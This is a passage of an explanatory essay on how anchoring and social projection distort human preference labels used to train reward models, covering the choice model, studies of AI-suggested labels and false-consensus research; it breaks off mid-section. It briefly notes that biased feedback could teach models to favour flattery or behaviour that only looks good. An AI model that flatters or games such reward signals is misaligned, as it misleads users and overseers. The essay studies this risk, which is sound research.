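# Reducing anchoring and social projection in the human preference labels that train reward models

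## How human judgements become a reward model, and where bias can enter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output by predicting how much people would like it. Developers train it on preference labels, which are recorded judgements that one output is better than another. These judgements come from raters, who are people the developer pays or asks to compare outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a chatbot or other AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the labels can therefore affect the finished system.

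Psychologists have long studied two such errors. Anchoring pulls a person's judgement towards a value or answer they considered earlier, even if it is irrelevant. Social projection is relying too much on one's own views or tastes when judging those of others. Psychologists have reduced both in laboratory experiments, sometimes by letting people watch others make and correct the same kind of judgement.

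### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to explain financial terms. The prompt, from a first-time buyer, is "What is a mortgage?" Answer A is two short paragraphs in plain words. Answer B is a page long and includes the formula for monthly repayments. A rater reads both and chooses A. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice as one preference label. Some developers instead ask raters to score each answer, say from 1 to 7, and derive the preference from the two scores.

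*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the usual reasons for collecting comparisons. After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model often does not behave as its developer wants, and no program can check an answer for a quality such as helpfulness. People could write good answers for the model to imitate, but writing answers is slower and more expensive than judging them, and a set of good answers contains no information about which of two responses is better.

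To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The standard one is the logistic choice model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the numerical rewards of the two answers, given the prompt. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the rater picks the answer with the higher reward. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, a rater with β = 1 picks A about 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 about 95%. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, whatever their rewards.

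This model predicts choices from β and the difference between two rewards, so its predictions stay the same if every reward rises by ten, or if β doubles and every reward halves. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful rater from a large difference in quality. Developers commonly set β to 1, so the size of the reward differences reflects both.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each label, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), and changes the model's parameters to reduce it. Suppose a rater chose answer A over answer B, but the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.9. With β = 1, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of only 33%. The loss is about 1.1, and the correction raises A's score and lowers B's. Because a neural network computes the scores, the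 same correction also tends to move the scores of similar answers, including ones that no rater will ever read. Short, plain explanations like A gain a little, and pages with formulas like B lose a little.

In the last stage, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation instead uses the preference labels to train the chatbot without reinforcement learning. Many developers have replaced some raters with AI judges. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift towards automated judging to cut cost and variability, and reports that raters often agree too little on complex reasoning or coding tasks to give a good training signal. However, AI judges have their own biases and still depend on people at some point. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity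 for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement".

The choice model assumes that raters pick the answer with the lower reward only by chance. It has no term for a number shown beside answer B, or for whose taste the rater had in mind. If factors like these lead raters to pick B more often, the fitted reward of B goes up.

### Noise and bias

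Random errors are less worrying than bias because they average out. Suppose 70% of raters, judging carefully, would pick answer A. An estimate of that share has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels and about 0.5 with 10,000. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a developer can reduce it by paying for more labels.

Now suppose the interface displays a high score beside answer B, and this pulls the share who pick A down to 60%. Ten thousand labels will then give an estimate very close to 60%. The developer has measured the wrong quantity precisely, and another ten thousand labels would add precision without correcting the error. This is systematic error, or statistical bias. Pooling several raters per item does not remove it unless their errors differ. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl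 and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safety research. Human researchers share biases, so their errors correlate, and a conclusion that ignores the correlation can be badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence is.

Length is the best-documented example in preference labels. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people assess outputs of different quality levels, raters tended to prefer the better output, which was also often the longer one. The researchers therefore regenerated the lower-quality outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and had returning raters judge 300 matched comparisons. About 66% of the better outputs' original advantage, counted above chance, was associated with length. This figure is approximate because it assumes that being longer helps an excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Still, collecting more labels would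 not reduce an effect of roughly this size.

Overall accuracy can hide a systematic error. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items with reference answers. Committees of three unassisted raters, deciding by plurality, were correct on 62.5% of items. When raters first received three candidate answers from Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, committees were correct on 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, committee accuracy was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without them. On the items that Sonnet got right, it was 7.3 points higher with the candidates. The raters' errors were therefore more aligned with the model's when they saw its answers. Shi and colleagues treat this as a comparison of conditions, not proof of cause, and relying on a model's suggestion is broader than anchoring and can be sensible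 when the model is usually right. Even so, checks for bias should look for this pattern, in which average accuracy is similar but the errors fall on different items.

### Anchoring, projection and the vocabulary of debiasing

In an everyday case of anchoring, a house buyer reads the asking price and then estimates what the house is worth. The estimate tends to be closer to the asking price than it otherwise would be, even if the seller chose that price arbitrarily. In the mortgage example, the rater might see that an earlier reviewer gave answer B a 6 out of 7 and then give it a 5, when they would have given it a 3 without seeing that score.

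Social projection means using oneself as evidence about other people. Someone who loves very hot food, for example, might order it for the whole table, confident that most of the guests will enjoy it. When people overestimate how many others agree with them, it is called the false consensus effect. The mortgage rater could project too. Suppose the rater works in a bank and the instructions ask which answer a first-time buyer would find more useful. The rater finds the repayment formula helpful, assumes that buyers would as well, and picks B. Projection is reasonable up to a point, since a rater usually has something in common with other people, but it becomes an error when raters give their own reactions too much weight.

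Debiasing means any method that reduces a systematic error in judgement, by training the person, changing the task or correcting the data afterwards. Observational learning is learning a task by watching another person perform it, without performing it oneself. A worked example is a task shown with its solution and the steps that lead to it. The two overlap when the learner watches somebody talk through a solution, but a worked example can also be printed, with no person to watch.

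Experimenters report how well a method works as an effect size, a difference in units of standard deviation, and two versions of it are easy to confuse:

- d compares groups. It is the difference between the trained group's mean and the untrained group's mean, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.
- dz compares the same people before and after. It is the mean of their individual changes, divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

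Suppose a training session lowers a bias score by 5 points on a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10. A comparison between trained and untrained groups gives a d of 0.5. If the experimenter instead tests the same people twice, and their two scores correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so dz is about 0.8 even though the reduction is still 5 points. Without an untrained group, the before-and-after difference also includes any improvement that came from taking the test a second time.

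### When a preference label counts as wrong

The question "Is this code correct?" has an answer, and running the code against good tests will usually reveal it. The error in a label of this kind is its distance from the known answer. Shi and colleagues could measure their raters' accuracy because they used only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate.

"Which of these two poems do you prefer?" has no answer key. To call such a label biased, one has to name a standard that it misses. One candidate is the rater's considered judgement, the choice the same person would make with time, attention and no irrelevant influence. Shah and colleagues rely on something like it when they describe biases as leading to decisions that people would not endorse on deeper reflection. Another candidate is the preferences of the intended users. The two can conflict. Our banker may think the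 matter over for an hour and still prefer the page with the formula, while first-time buyers prefer the two plain paragraphs. A label for B is then sound by the first standard and wrong by the second, and the developer has to decide which one the label is meant to serve. (Some researchers doubt that raters always have a settled preference for a label to record.)

Much of what raters judge falls between code and poems. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "fuzzy tasks" for work without clear evaluation criteria, and they regard human judgement of such work as systematically flawed. Whether even a preference for length is an error depends on the standard applied, since extra length may carry information that users want.

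The choice of standard also determines how a researcher can detect each bias. A researcher can test for anchoring without knowing the correct labels, by randomly splitting raters into two groups and showing both groups the same outputs with different irrelevant numbers beside them. If the groups' labels differ by more than chance would explain, the numbers influenced at least some raters. Social projection is harder to detect because the researcher has to find out what the people whose preferences the raters are guessing actually want, then compare that with the guesses. Raters asked only for their own preferences cannot make this error, because they are not guessing what anyone else wants.

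### Who raises the problem now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes human error in training signals in its research agenda. Its *Cognitive Science* page lists ways raters could introduce systematic error: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The page assumes that outputs have a true quality that is knowable in principle, an assumption that fits code better than poetry. It proposes studying several remedies, including weighting labels by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss before they rate, and giving them more time. Pooling and weighting would help least with a bias that most raters share and feel sure about. None of the research problems listed concerns training raters to avoid a particular bias such as anchoring.

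*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, the first of which is "biased and context-sensitive judgement". It lists plural and contested values separately, which is useful because two raters who disagree about values need not be making a mistake. An overlapping group mentions anchoring in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. They write that the distortions known from decades of research on judgement contaminate the feedback used to train production systems, but also that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text. If so little research has been done, the contamination is so far more a well-motivated expectation than a measured fact.

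Shah and colleagues write more cautiously that the biases "likely also affect" raters' preference judgements. Their candidates include primacy and recency effects, acquiescence, risk aversion and egocentric bias. They cite the 1977 study by Lee Ross and others that introduced the false consensus effect as their source for egocentric bias. They suggest that this bias might lead raters to endorse responses that match their own beliefs, which might teach reward models to favour flattery. They do not list anchoring, although primacy effects are closely related to it.

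Researchers studying how to supervise very capable systems share this worry. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confirmation bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that only looks good.

Some methods, observational learning in particular, reduce anchoring and social projection in the laboratory, but it is not yet known whether they would also do so in preference labels. That depends on how strongly the two biases affect labelling, how much of them a reward model learns, and transfer, which means applying a trained skill to tasks other than those used in training. No known trial has tested observational training on preference labels directly, so for now any answer has to combine evidence that different fields collected for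 different purposes.

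## How anchoring enters preference labels

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the United Nations.

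The anchors that raters see are usually a colleague's score, the answer they judged a moment ago, or a label that an AI has suggested. Each of these may contain some information about the answer they are judging, so raters may be partly right to let it influence them. This makes anchoring harder to identify in preference labels than in laboratory experiments that use irrelevant anchors.

### Two explanations, and the remedies they imply

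Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, adjust in the right direction and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later studied cases where people supply the starting value themselves. For example, many people asked for the freezing point of vodka start from that of water, which they know is too high, and go down until they reach a plausible temperature. They therefore tend to stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest the starting value. If anchoring works this way, anything that keeps people adjusting for longer, such as a warning, more time or payment for accuracy, should reduce it. Epley and Gilovich found that warnings and payment helped with starting values people had thought of themselves, but not with values the experimenter gave them, and most of a rater's anchors also come from outside.

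Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism in 1997, called selective accessibility. Suppose a rater sees that a colleague gave the mortgage answer with the repayment formula a 6 out of 7. The rater considers whether 6 could be right and looks for reasons it might be, such as that the formula is correct and the answer is thorough. When the rater then chooses a score, these reasons come to mind more easily than reasons against a 6. On this account, extra effort does little because the rater spends it on reasons that favor the anchor. A remedy has to bring the opposing reasons to mind, for instance by asking the rater why the anchor might be wrong.

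Studies have cast doubt on both accounts. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, varied many conditions at once using anchors that the experimenters provided. Mental load and more extreme anchors increased the effect, while debiasing and less informative anchors reduced it. The pattern fitted adjustment, or an account based on noise in people's estimates, better than it fitted selective accessibility. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of the one-directional movement away from the anchor that the adjustment account requires. Weber and Röseler (2025) conclude that the effect is very robust but that its mechanism is still unclear. A developer therefore cannot choose a remedy on theory alone.

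Some of the metastudy's findings are useful whichever theory of anchoring is right. Paying people for accuracy had little or no effect on anchoring. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate also had little or no effect, so moving a suggested score to the previous screen would probably not protect raters from anchoring. People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring, so professional raters may be less susceptible.

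### The size of the effect

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average of g = 0.825 (95% CI 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the between-group d, corrected for small samples. At this effect size, the average person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw the low one. The average remains large after correction for extensive publication bias.

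The average effect is a poor guide to any particular labelling task because about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, not chance. Effects were smaller or absent when people merely happened to see a number, when the anchor was a random number, and when it measured something different from the estimate. An item number in the corner of a rater's screen may therefore not affect the rating. A colleague's score for the same answer on the same scale is much closer to the conditions that produce large effects.

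Testing raters and turning away those who anchor most is unlikely to work with current tests. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that researchers cannot yet measure an individual's susceptibility reliably.

### Anchors in a labelling task

Raters can encounter at least five kinds of anchor. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and much of it comes from tasks that only resemble preference labelling.

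| Anchor | What shifts | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A label suggested by an AI | The rater's label moves towards the suggestion | Experiments on tagging text, checking data and safety questions |
| The previous item | A score moves towards the previous score; a yes-or-no label tends to differ from the previous label | Crowdsourced ratings of translations and judgements about sentences |
| The starting point of a slider | Scores bunch around the starting point | Inference from laboratory anchoring |
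| A reference answer | Outputs that resemble it gain | Inference, with some support from studies of suggested answers |
| The first answer read | The choice moves towards the first answer, or sometimes the second | Preference labels |

### Labels that an AI suggests

Many labelling projects now use pre-annotation, in which people review an AI's label instead of starting from nothing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time, and judged whether a greenhouse-gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Accepting a wrong suggestion counted as under-correction, and rejecting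 a right one counted as over-correction.

Participants caught some types of error much more often than others. They rejected 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They rejected only 31% of the figures that broke a definition in the instructions.

The researchers also randomised three features of the task. Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, which led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw data, at 68% against 66%, but no different in a regression model. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones, which made no difference to how they treated later suggestions. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they were among the most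 accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but the result agrees with the metastudy and counts against the idea that people accept bad suggestions simply because they are not trying.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more suggestions, including some correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Researchers cannot randomise attitudes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the association, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

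Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their figures combine the effect of anchoring with the ordinary difficulty of the task. Someone who did not understand the definitions would miss the same errors without any AI. The task also had a right answer, unlike most preference labeling tasks.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) is more informative about anchoring itself because it includes a comparison group. In the study, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. The task requires interpretation, and people working alone often disagreed. For each of 200 quotes from New York, five people worked without help, and other groups of five saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested. Without help, a majority of the five applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had suggested. In the groups that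 saw the suggestions, a majority applied between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the tags came from an AI made little difference.

Seeing GPT-4's tags changed what the data appeared to show. People working alone tagged four quotes with "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination, while people who saw GPT-4's tags as text applied it to 19. The suggestions made people more confident but did not save time, though participants who saw them also had an extra question to answer. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked alone and 38% when the interface highlighted the tags in advance. A project manager who treated agreement between workers as a sign of quality would have concluded that the labels had improved.

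GPT-4 is an old model, and if a newer one gave better suggestions, people would have better reasons to follow them. Their labels would still be less independent of the AI than they looked.

In a study by Shi and colleagues, raters caught fewer of the model's mistakes when they saw its answers. The interface listed up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's ranking, so raters could not simply defer to the first answer or to a confidence score. Even so, when the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 16% of the time on conversation items from an emotional intelligence benchmark and 11% on a deception test, which is worse than picking at random. The wrong answers evidently looked convincing because of their content, not their position or ranking. However, the model's mistakes on these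 items were tempting, and raters might have made many of them without seeing its answers.

In the same study, unassisted committees of raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, compared with 81.2% for committees that saw candidate answers. The assisted committees were more accurate on safe plans.

Raters who often accept an AI's verdict may be anchoring on it or sensibly taking advice. Showing them the AI's evidence without its verdict helps distinguish the two. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment from *Human-AI Complementarity* in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. If adding the verdict makes raters rely on the AI less appropriately, anchoring is at least part of the problem.

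### The previous item, the slider and the reference answer

People who rate a long series of outputs bring an anchor of their own to each one, namely the score they have just given. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for its influence in existing datasets with a simple regression:

current score = a + b × previous score + c × expert score + noise

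The expert score accounts for the item's quality. If people judge each item on its merits, b should be zero. A positive b means scores move towards the previous score, as anchoring predicts, while a negative b means they move away from it. Scores can move away because a bad item makes the next one look better by contrast, or because people expect labels to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black.

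Mathur and colleagues found drift in both directions. In one dataset, crowdworkers used a 100-point slider to score how well machine translations preserved the meaning of a sentence. Here b was positive but small, at 0.030 for the most reliable workers. If the previous translation scored one standard deviation higher, the current one gained 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whom the quality checks had rejected, b was 0.192. For the reliable workers it also fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, possibly because they were settling into the scale. (Calibration sets, which show raters selected items at the start, aim to speed up this process.)

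A small b can still matter when all workers see the items in the same order. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the same sequence. This comparison does not adjust for the quality of the second translation, so the regression estimates the size of the effect more reliably. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn this shared error into noise that averaging can reduce.

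In yes-or-no tasks, b was negative. When people judged which of two events in a text happened first, workers who were at least 60% accurate had about 43% lower odds of giving a particular label if they had given it to the previous item. The effect was smaller but in the same direction when people judged whether one sentence followed from another. When people rated headlines for emotion, the more accurate workers showed no reliable effect. They gave six other ratings between consecutive scores for the same emotion, which may have weakened any anchor.

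Researchers have found similar effects in related tasks. In Carsten Eickhoff's 2018 experiments, crowdworkers judged how relevant documents were to a search. According to the summary in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), the other documents on offer affected their judgements, as did fellow workers' answers (the bandwagon effect). Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that labels change with the order in which people see the items.

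The order of questions about a single item matters too. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% if it came after. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) similarly found that crowdworkers' scores on one criterion influenced their scores on others. A rater who has just given the page-long mortgage answer top marks for accuracy may then be generous about its clarity.

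There is less evidence on sliders. Every slider in the translation data started at the midpoint, so there is no other starting point to compare it with. Adjustment theory suggests that scores would bunch around the starting point. If a slider starts at 50, an answer that deserves 80 might receive 75, and one that deserves 20 might receive 25. The preference derived from the two scores would be the same, but the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 50, and pairs with closer scores could become ties.

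Reference answers are a harder case because developers show them to raters in order to influence them. If the reference states the correct interest rate, raters should mark down outputs that get the rate wrong. The problem is that raters may also favor outputs that resemble the reference in irrelevant ways. For example, a reference answer to "What is a mortgage?" that includes the repayment formula may make the page-long answer look complete and the two plain paragraphs look thin, even though a first-time buyer has no use for the formula. No experiment described here isolates this effect, so its direction is inferred from how people treat suggested answers.

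### Pairwise choice

Raters choosing between two answers have no numerical scale, and so no slider or previous score to anchor on, but they still have to read one answer before the other. A checklist in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) on biases in crowdsourced data treats two effects of reading order as anchoring: primacy, where the first thing people see has too much influence, and recency, where the last thing does. Only primacy fits the usual definition of anchoring, though either would distort a label.

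Reading order is the only anchor with good evidence from real preference labels, and its effect looks small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, raters preferred the second response more often, by a margin of 5.1%. The researchers suggest recency as one reason, but note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) avoids this ambiguity because the positions were random. In its 27,734 comparisons, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, but all three AI judges tested favoured it, one of them more than 60% of the time.

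An even split overall could still hide some raters who favour the first answer and others who favour the second. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI answers in several languages, provides evidence on this because it repeated 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. Human judgements were over 90% consistent on average. The inconsistent judgements include ordinary changes of mind, so the share of choices that depended on position must be smaller still.

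The bias towards answers near the top may be worse when raters choose from longer lists. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) found that people choosing the best answer to a question strongly favoured those near the top. This bias grew with the number of answers and with how popular an answer appeared to be. The participants were using a question-answering system, not comparing two chatbot outputs, but developers who ask raters to pick the best of many outputs should expect a similar bias.

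The choice model from the previous section shows where a small pull would do most damage. Add a term s for the anchor's pull towards answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)) + s)

With β = 1 and s = 0.2, the anchor raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to about 55% if the two answers have equal rewards, but only from 95% to 96% if A's reward is higher by 3. An average over all pairs can therefore understate the effect on close ones, and close pairs are common. When two responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had equal helpfulness scores, raters showed a consistent preference for one of them in only 45.5% of cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels represent no genuine preference. If so, raters in those cases would have little basis for resisting an anchor.

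Sequence effects probably persist in pairwise choice as well. When people decided which of two events came first, they tended to avoid repeating their previous label. A rater who has just chosen the left-hand answer might similarly lean towards the right-hand one next time. If the positions are random, this mostly adds noise, because the lean favours good and bad answers equally often.

A suggested preference stays attached to a particular answer. If an AI judge favours long answers and raters see its choice beside each pair, their labels will also favour the longer answer, wherever it appears on the screen. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) names anchoring among the biases that can distort expressed preferences, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes distortion from the conditions under which raters work as "plausible and testable".

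*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had people compare pairs of AI outputs alongside a sentence designed to favour one of them, then switched the sentence to favour the other. This test could be adapted to measure how far an AI judge's recommendation moves preference labels, by replacing the sentence with the recommendation and adding a group that sees no recommendation. The tagging experiment suggests that the effect could be considerably larger than the effect of reading order.

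## How raters project their own preferences onto others

Anchors come from outside the rater, usually from something on the screen. Raters also bring their own preferences to the task, and whether these cause errors depends on the question they are answering.

When raters are asked "Which answer do you prefer?", they report their own preference. If a banker prefers the mortgage answer with the repayment formula and says so, the label is correct. But if the banker is asked "Which answer would a first-time buyer prefer?", they have to predict what other people would prefer, and the label may be wrong if they pick the same answer because it appeals to bankers.

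Instructions such as "Which answer is better?" do not tell raters whose preference to report. One rater will report their own taste while another tries to predict what a user would want, and the developer stores both labels in the same form. The two kinds of label fail for different reasons. If bankers accurately report their own preferences and the developer treats these as the preferences of first-time buyers, the developer has sampled the wrong people, and training the bankers to judge better would not help. Training might help if the bankers were trying to predict what buyers want, because social projection can distort their labels only when they are predicting other people's preferences.

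### The false consensus effect

In *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories ending in a choice between two options. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks the reader whether they like shopping there, then reveals that he has filmed their praise and asks them to let the supermarket use it in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, then said what they would do themselves. Students who would agree estimated 75.6% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. Across the four stories, students who chose the first option estimated on average that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while students who chose the second estimated that 48.5% would choose the first.

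In another study, 80 students placed themselves in categories describing their habits, fears and expectations, and estimated how many college students belonged in each. On 32 of the 34 usable items, students who placed themselves in a category gave it a higher estimate than students who did not, although many of the differences were small.

The effect concerns the difference between the two groups' estimates. Ross and colleagues point out that a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, and claim only that he finds his choice less unusual than other people do. People in the majority can even underestimate how many agree with them. In response to a story about coursework, 80% of the students preferred to write individual papers but guessed that only 67% of their peers would. The 20% who preferred group papers guessed that 54% would share their preference,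 a much larger error.

The same pattern appears in everyday purchases. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes a survey in which 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers thought that 69% of other people had too, and non-buyers thought that 29% had.

Replacing raters with AI judges might not avoid the problem. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the four Stanford stories to four language models available in early 2024. The models' free choices were too one-sided to compare, so the researchers told each model which option it had chosen. Every model gave significantly higher estimates of agreement with its assigned option in three of the four stories, though the effect was generally smaller than in people.

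### When projection is reasonable

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that researchers had been too quick to call this kind of projection a bias. If you have no idea how many people like a certain film, every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If you then watch the film and like it, you have a sample of one person, and your reaction is evidence about everyone else's.

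Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, work through the calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. There are 101 possible mixtures, from no blue chips to all blue, and each starts with a probability of about 0.0099. You draw one blue chip. Bayes' rule raises the probability of mixtures in which a blue chip was likely and lowers the others. The mixture with 80% blue chips rises to 0.0158, the mixture with 20% falls to about 0.0040, and the all-red mixture drops to zero. The average share of blue chips, weighted by these new probabilities, is two thirds. For large populations there is a shortcut:

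best estimate = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Here n is the number of people observed and k is the number of them who made the choice. If you know only your own choice, k and n are both 1, so your best estimate of the share of people who agree with you is 2/3. Someone who disliked the film should estimate that 1/3 of people liked it. Two people can therefore differ by 33 percentage points without either making a mistake in reasoning, although at least one estimate must be inaccurate. That difference is almost twice the average gap among the Stanford students. The detergent estimates were 40 points apart, slightly more than a uniform prior would justify even for people who knew nothing about anyone else's shopping.

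Dawes (1999) later put the argument in terms of correlation. If a choice is common, any one person is more likely to make it. The correlation runs both ways, so one person's choice is some evidence of how common it is. Dawes complained that even some psychology professors fail to understand this, and that the inference is called the "false consensus effect" when the one person observed is oneself.

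Stephen Hoch argued in 1987 that people who project can predict others more accurately than people who do not, because most people hold majority tastes most of the time. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with four film actors. 70% of people like each of the first two, and only 30% like each of the other two. If liking one actor is unrelated to liking another, about 65% of people have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% have tastes that correlate negatively. A person who knew nothing else would usually do well to guess that the actors they like are the popular ones.

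The figure of two thirds assumes that you have no other evidence and that you are like a random member of the group you are predicting. If you also know the choices of m other people, the formula implies that your own choice should move your estimate by 1/(m + 3). That is about 33 percentage points when m is 0 and about 4 when m is 20, so a rater who has seen many users' reactions should give their own very little weight. The second assumption fails for the banker, who is not a random first-time buyer, so the banker's love of the repayment formula is weaker evidence about buyers than the formula for k and n suggests.

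### Projecting too much

To separate reasonable projection from error, Krueger and Clement asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". The students then estimated what percentage of people would agree with each statement, and the researchers compared these estimates with figures from the inventory's manual.

The students' own answers correlated with their estimates at 0.35 on average. This projection could have been sensible, so the researchers also calculated how far each estimate was above or below the true percentage, and correlated this difference with the student's own answers. A positive correlation means that the student overestimated agreement with the statements they endorsed, compared with the others. This correlation averaged 0.16, and the researchers called it the truly false consensus effect.

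The same data support Hoch's defence of projection. The students' estimates correlated with the true percentages at only 0.07, and the correlation fell to 0.01 when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students projected too much, but their estimates would have had almost no accuracy without projection.

People with typical answers should project more than people with unusual ones, because their own answers are better evidence of how others will answer. But how much the students projected was unrelated to how typical their answers were (r = 0.003), so those with the least typical answers tended to show the largest truly false consensus effect. If raters behave the same way, a rater with unusual tastes will not know to discount them when predicting what others prefer.

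Another experiment compared how much weight people give to their own answer and to someone else's. Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then told them how another student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. Statistically, the other student's answer was as informative as their own. But their own answer made a difference of 21 percentage points to their final estimates of how many people would agree, while the other student's made a difference of less than 10. The students also expected the other student to project, apparently without noticing they were doing it themselves.

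The gap remained even when people had a lot of evidence about others. In another experiment, 222 students estimated how many participants in an earlier study had agreed to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. After imagining meeting 20 of those participants, all of whom had agreed, students who would have worn the board still gave estimates about 15 points higher than students who would have refused. With 20 other responses to go on, a student's own choice justifies a difference of less than 5 points. Krueger and Clement conclude that people treat their own response as a special kind of evidence instead of counting it as one observation among many.

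People project more onto groups they belong to than onto groups they do not. In a 1993 study by Krueger and Joanna Zeiger, people overprojected when estimating the answers of the general population or their own gender, but not when estimating those of the other gender. A 2005 meta-analysis by Jordan Robbins and Krueger confirmed that people project more onto their own groups.

This suggests that the wording of raters' instructions affects how much they project. Asking what "most people" or "users" would prefer may encourage projection, because most raters probably include themselves in both groups. A banker who bought a first home decades ago may project less when asked about "first-time buyers", but then needs some other basis for the prediction. A stereotype of the confused first-time buyer might be no more accurate than the banker's own taste. No study described here tests this on preference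 labels.

### What projection does to a pool of raters

The choice model can be extended to show how projection would enter a preference label. Call the difference in reward between answers A and B the reward gap. The users have one gap and the rater has another, and a rater who projects reports a mixture of the two:

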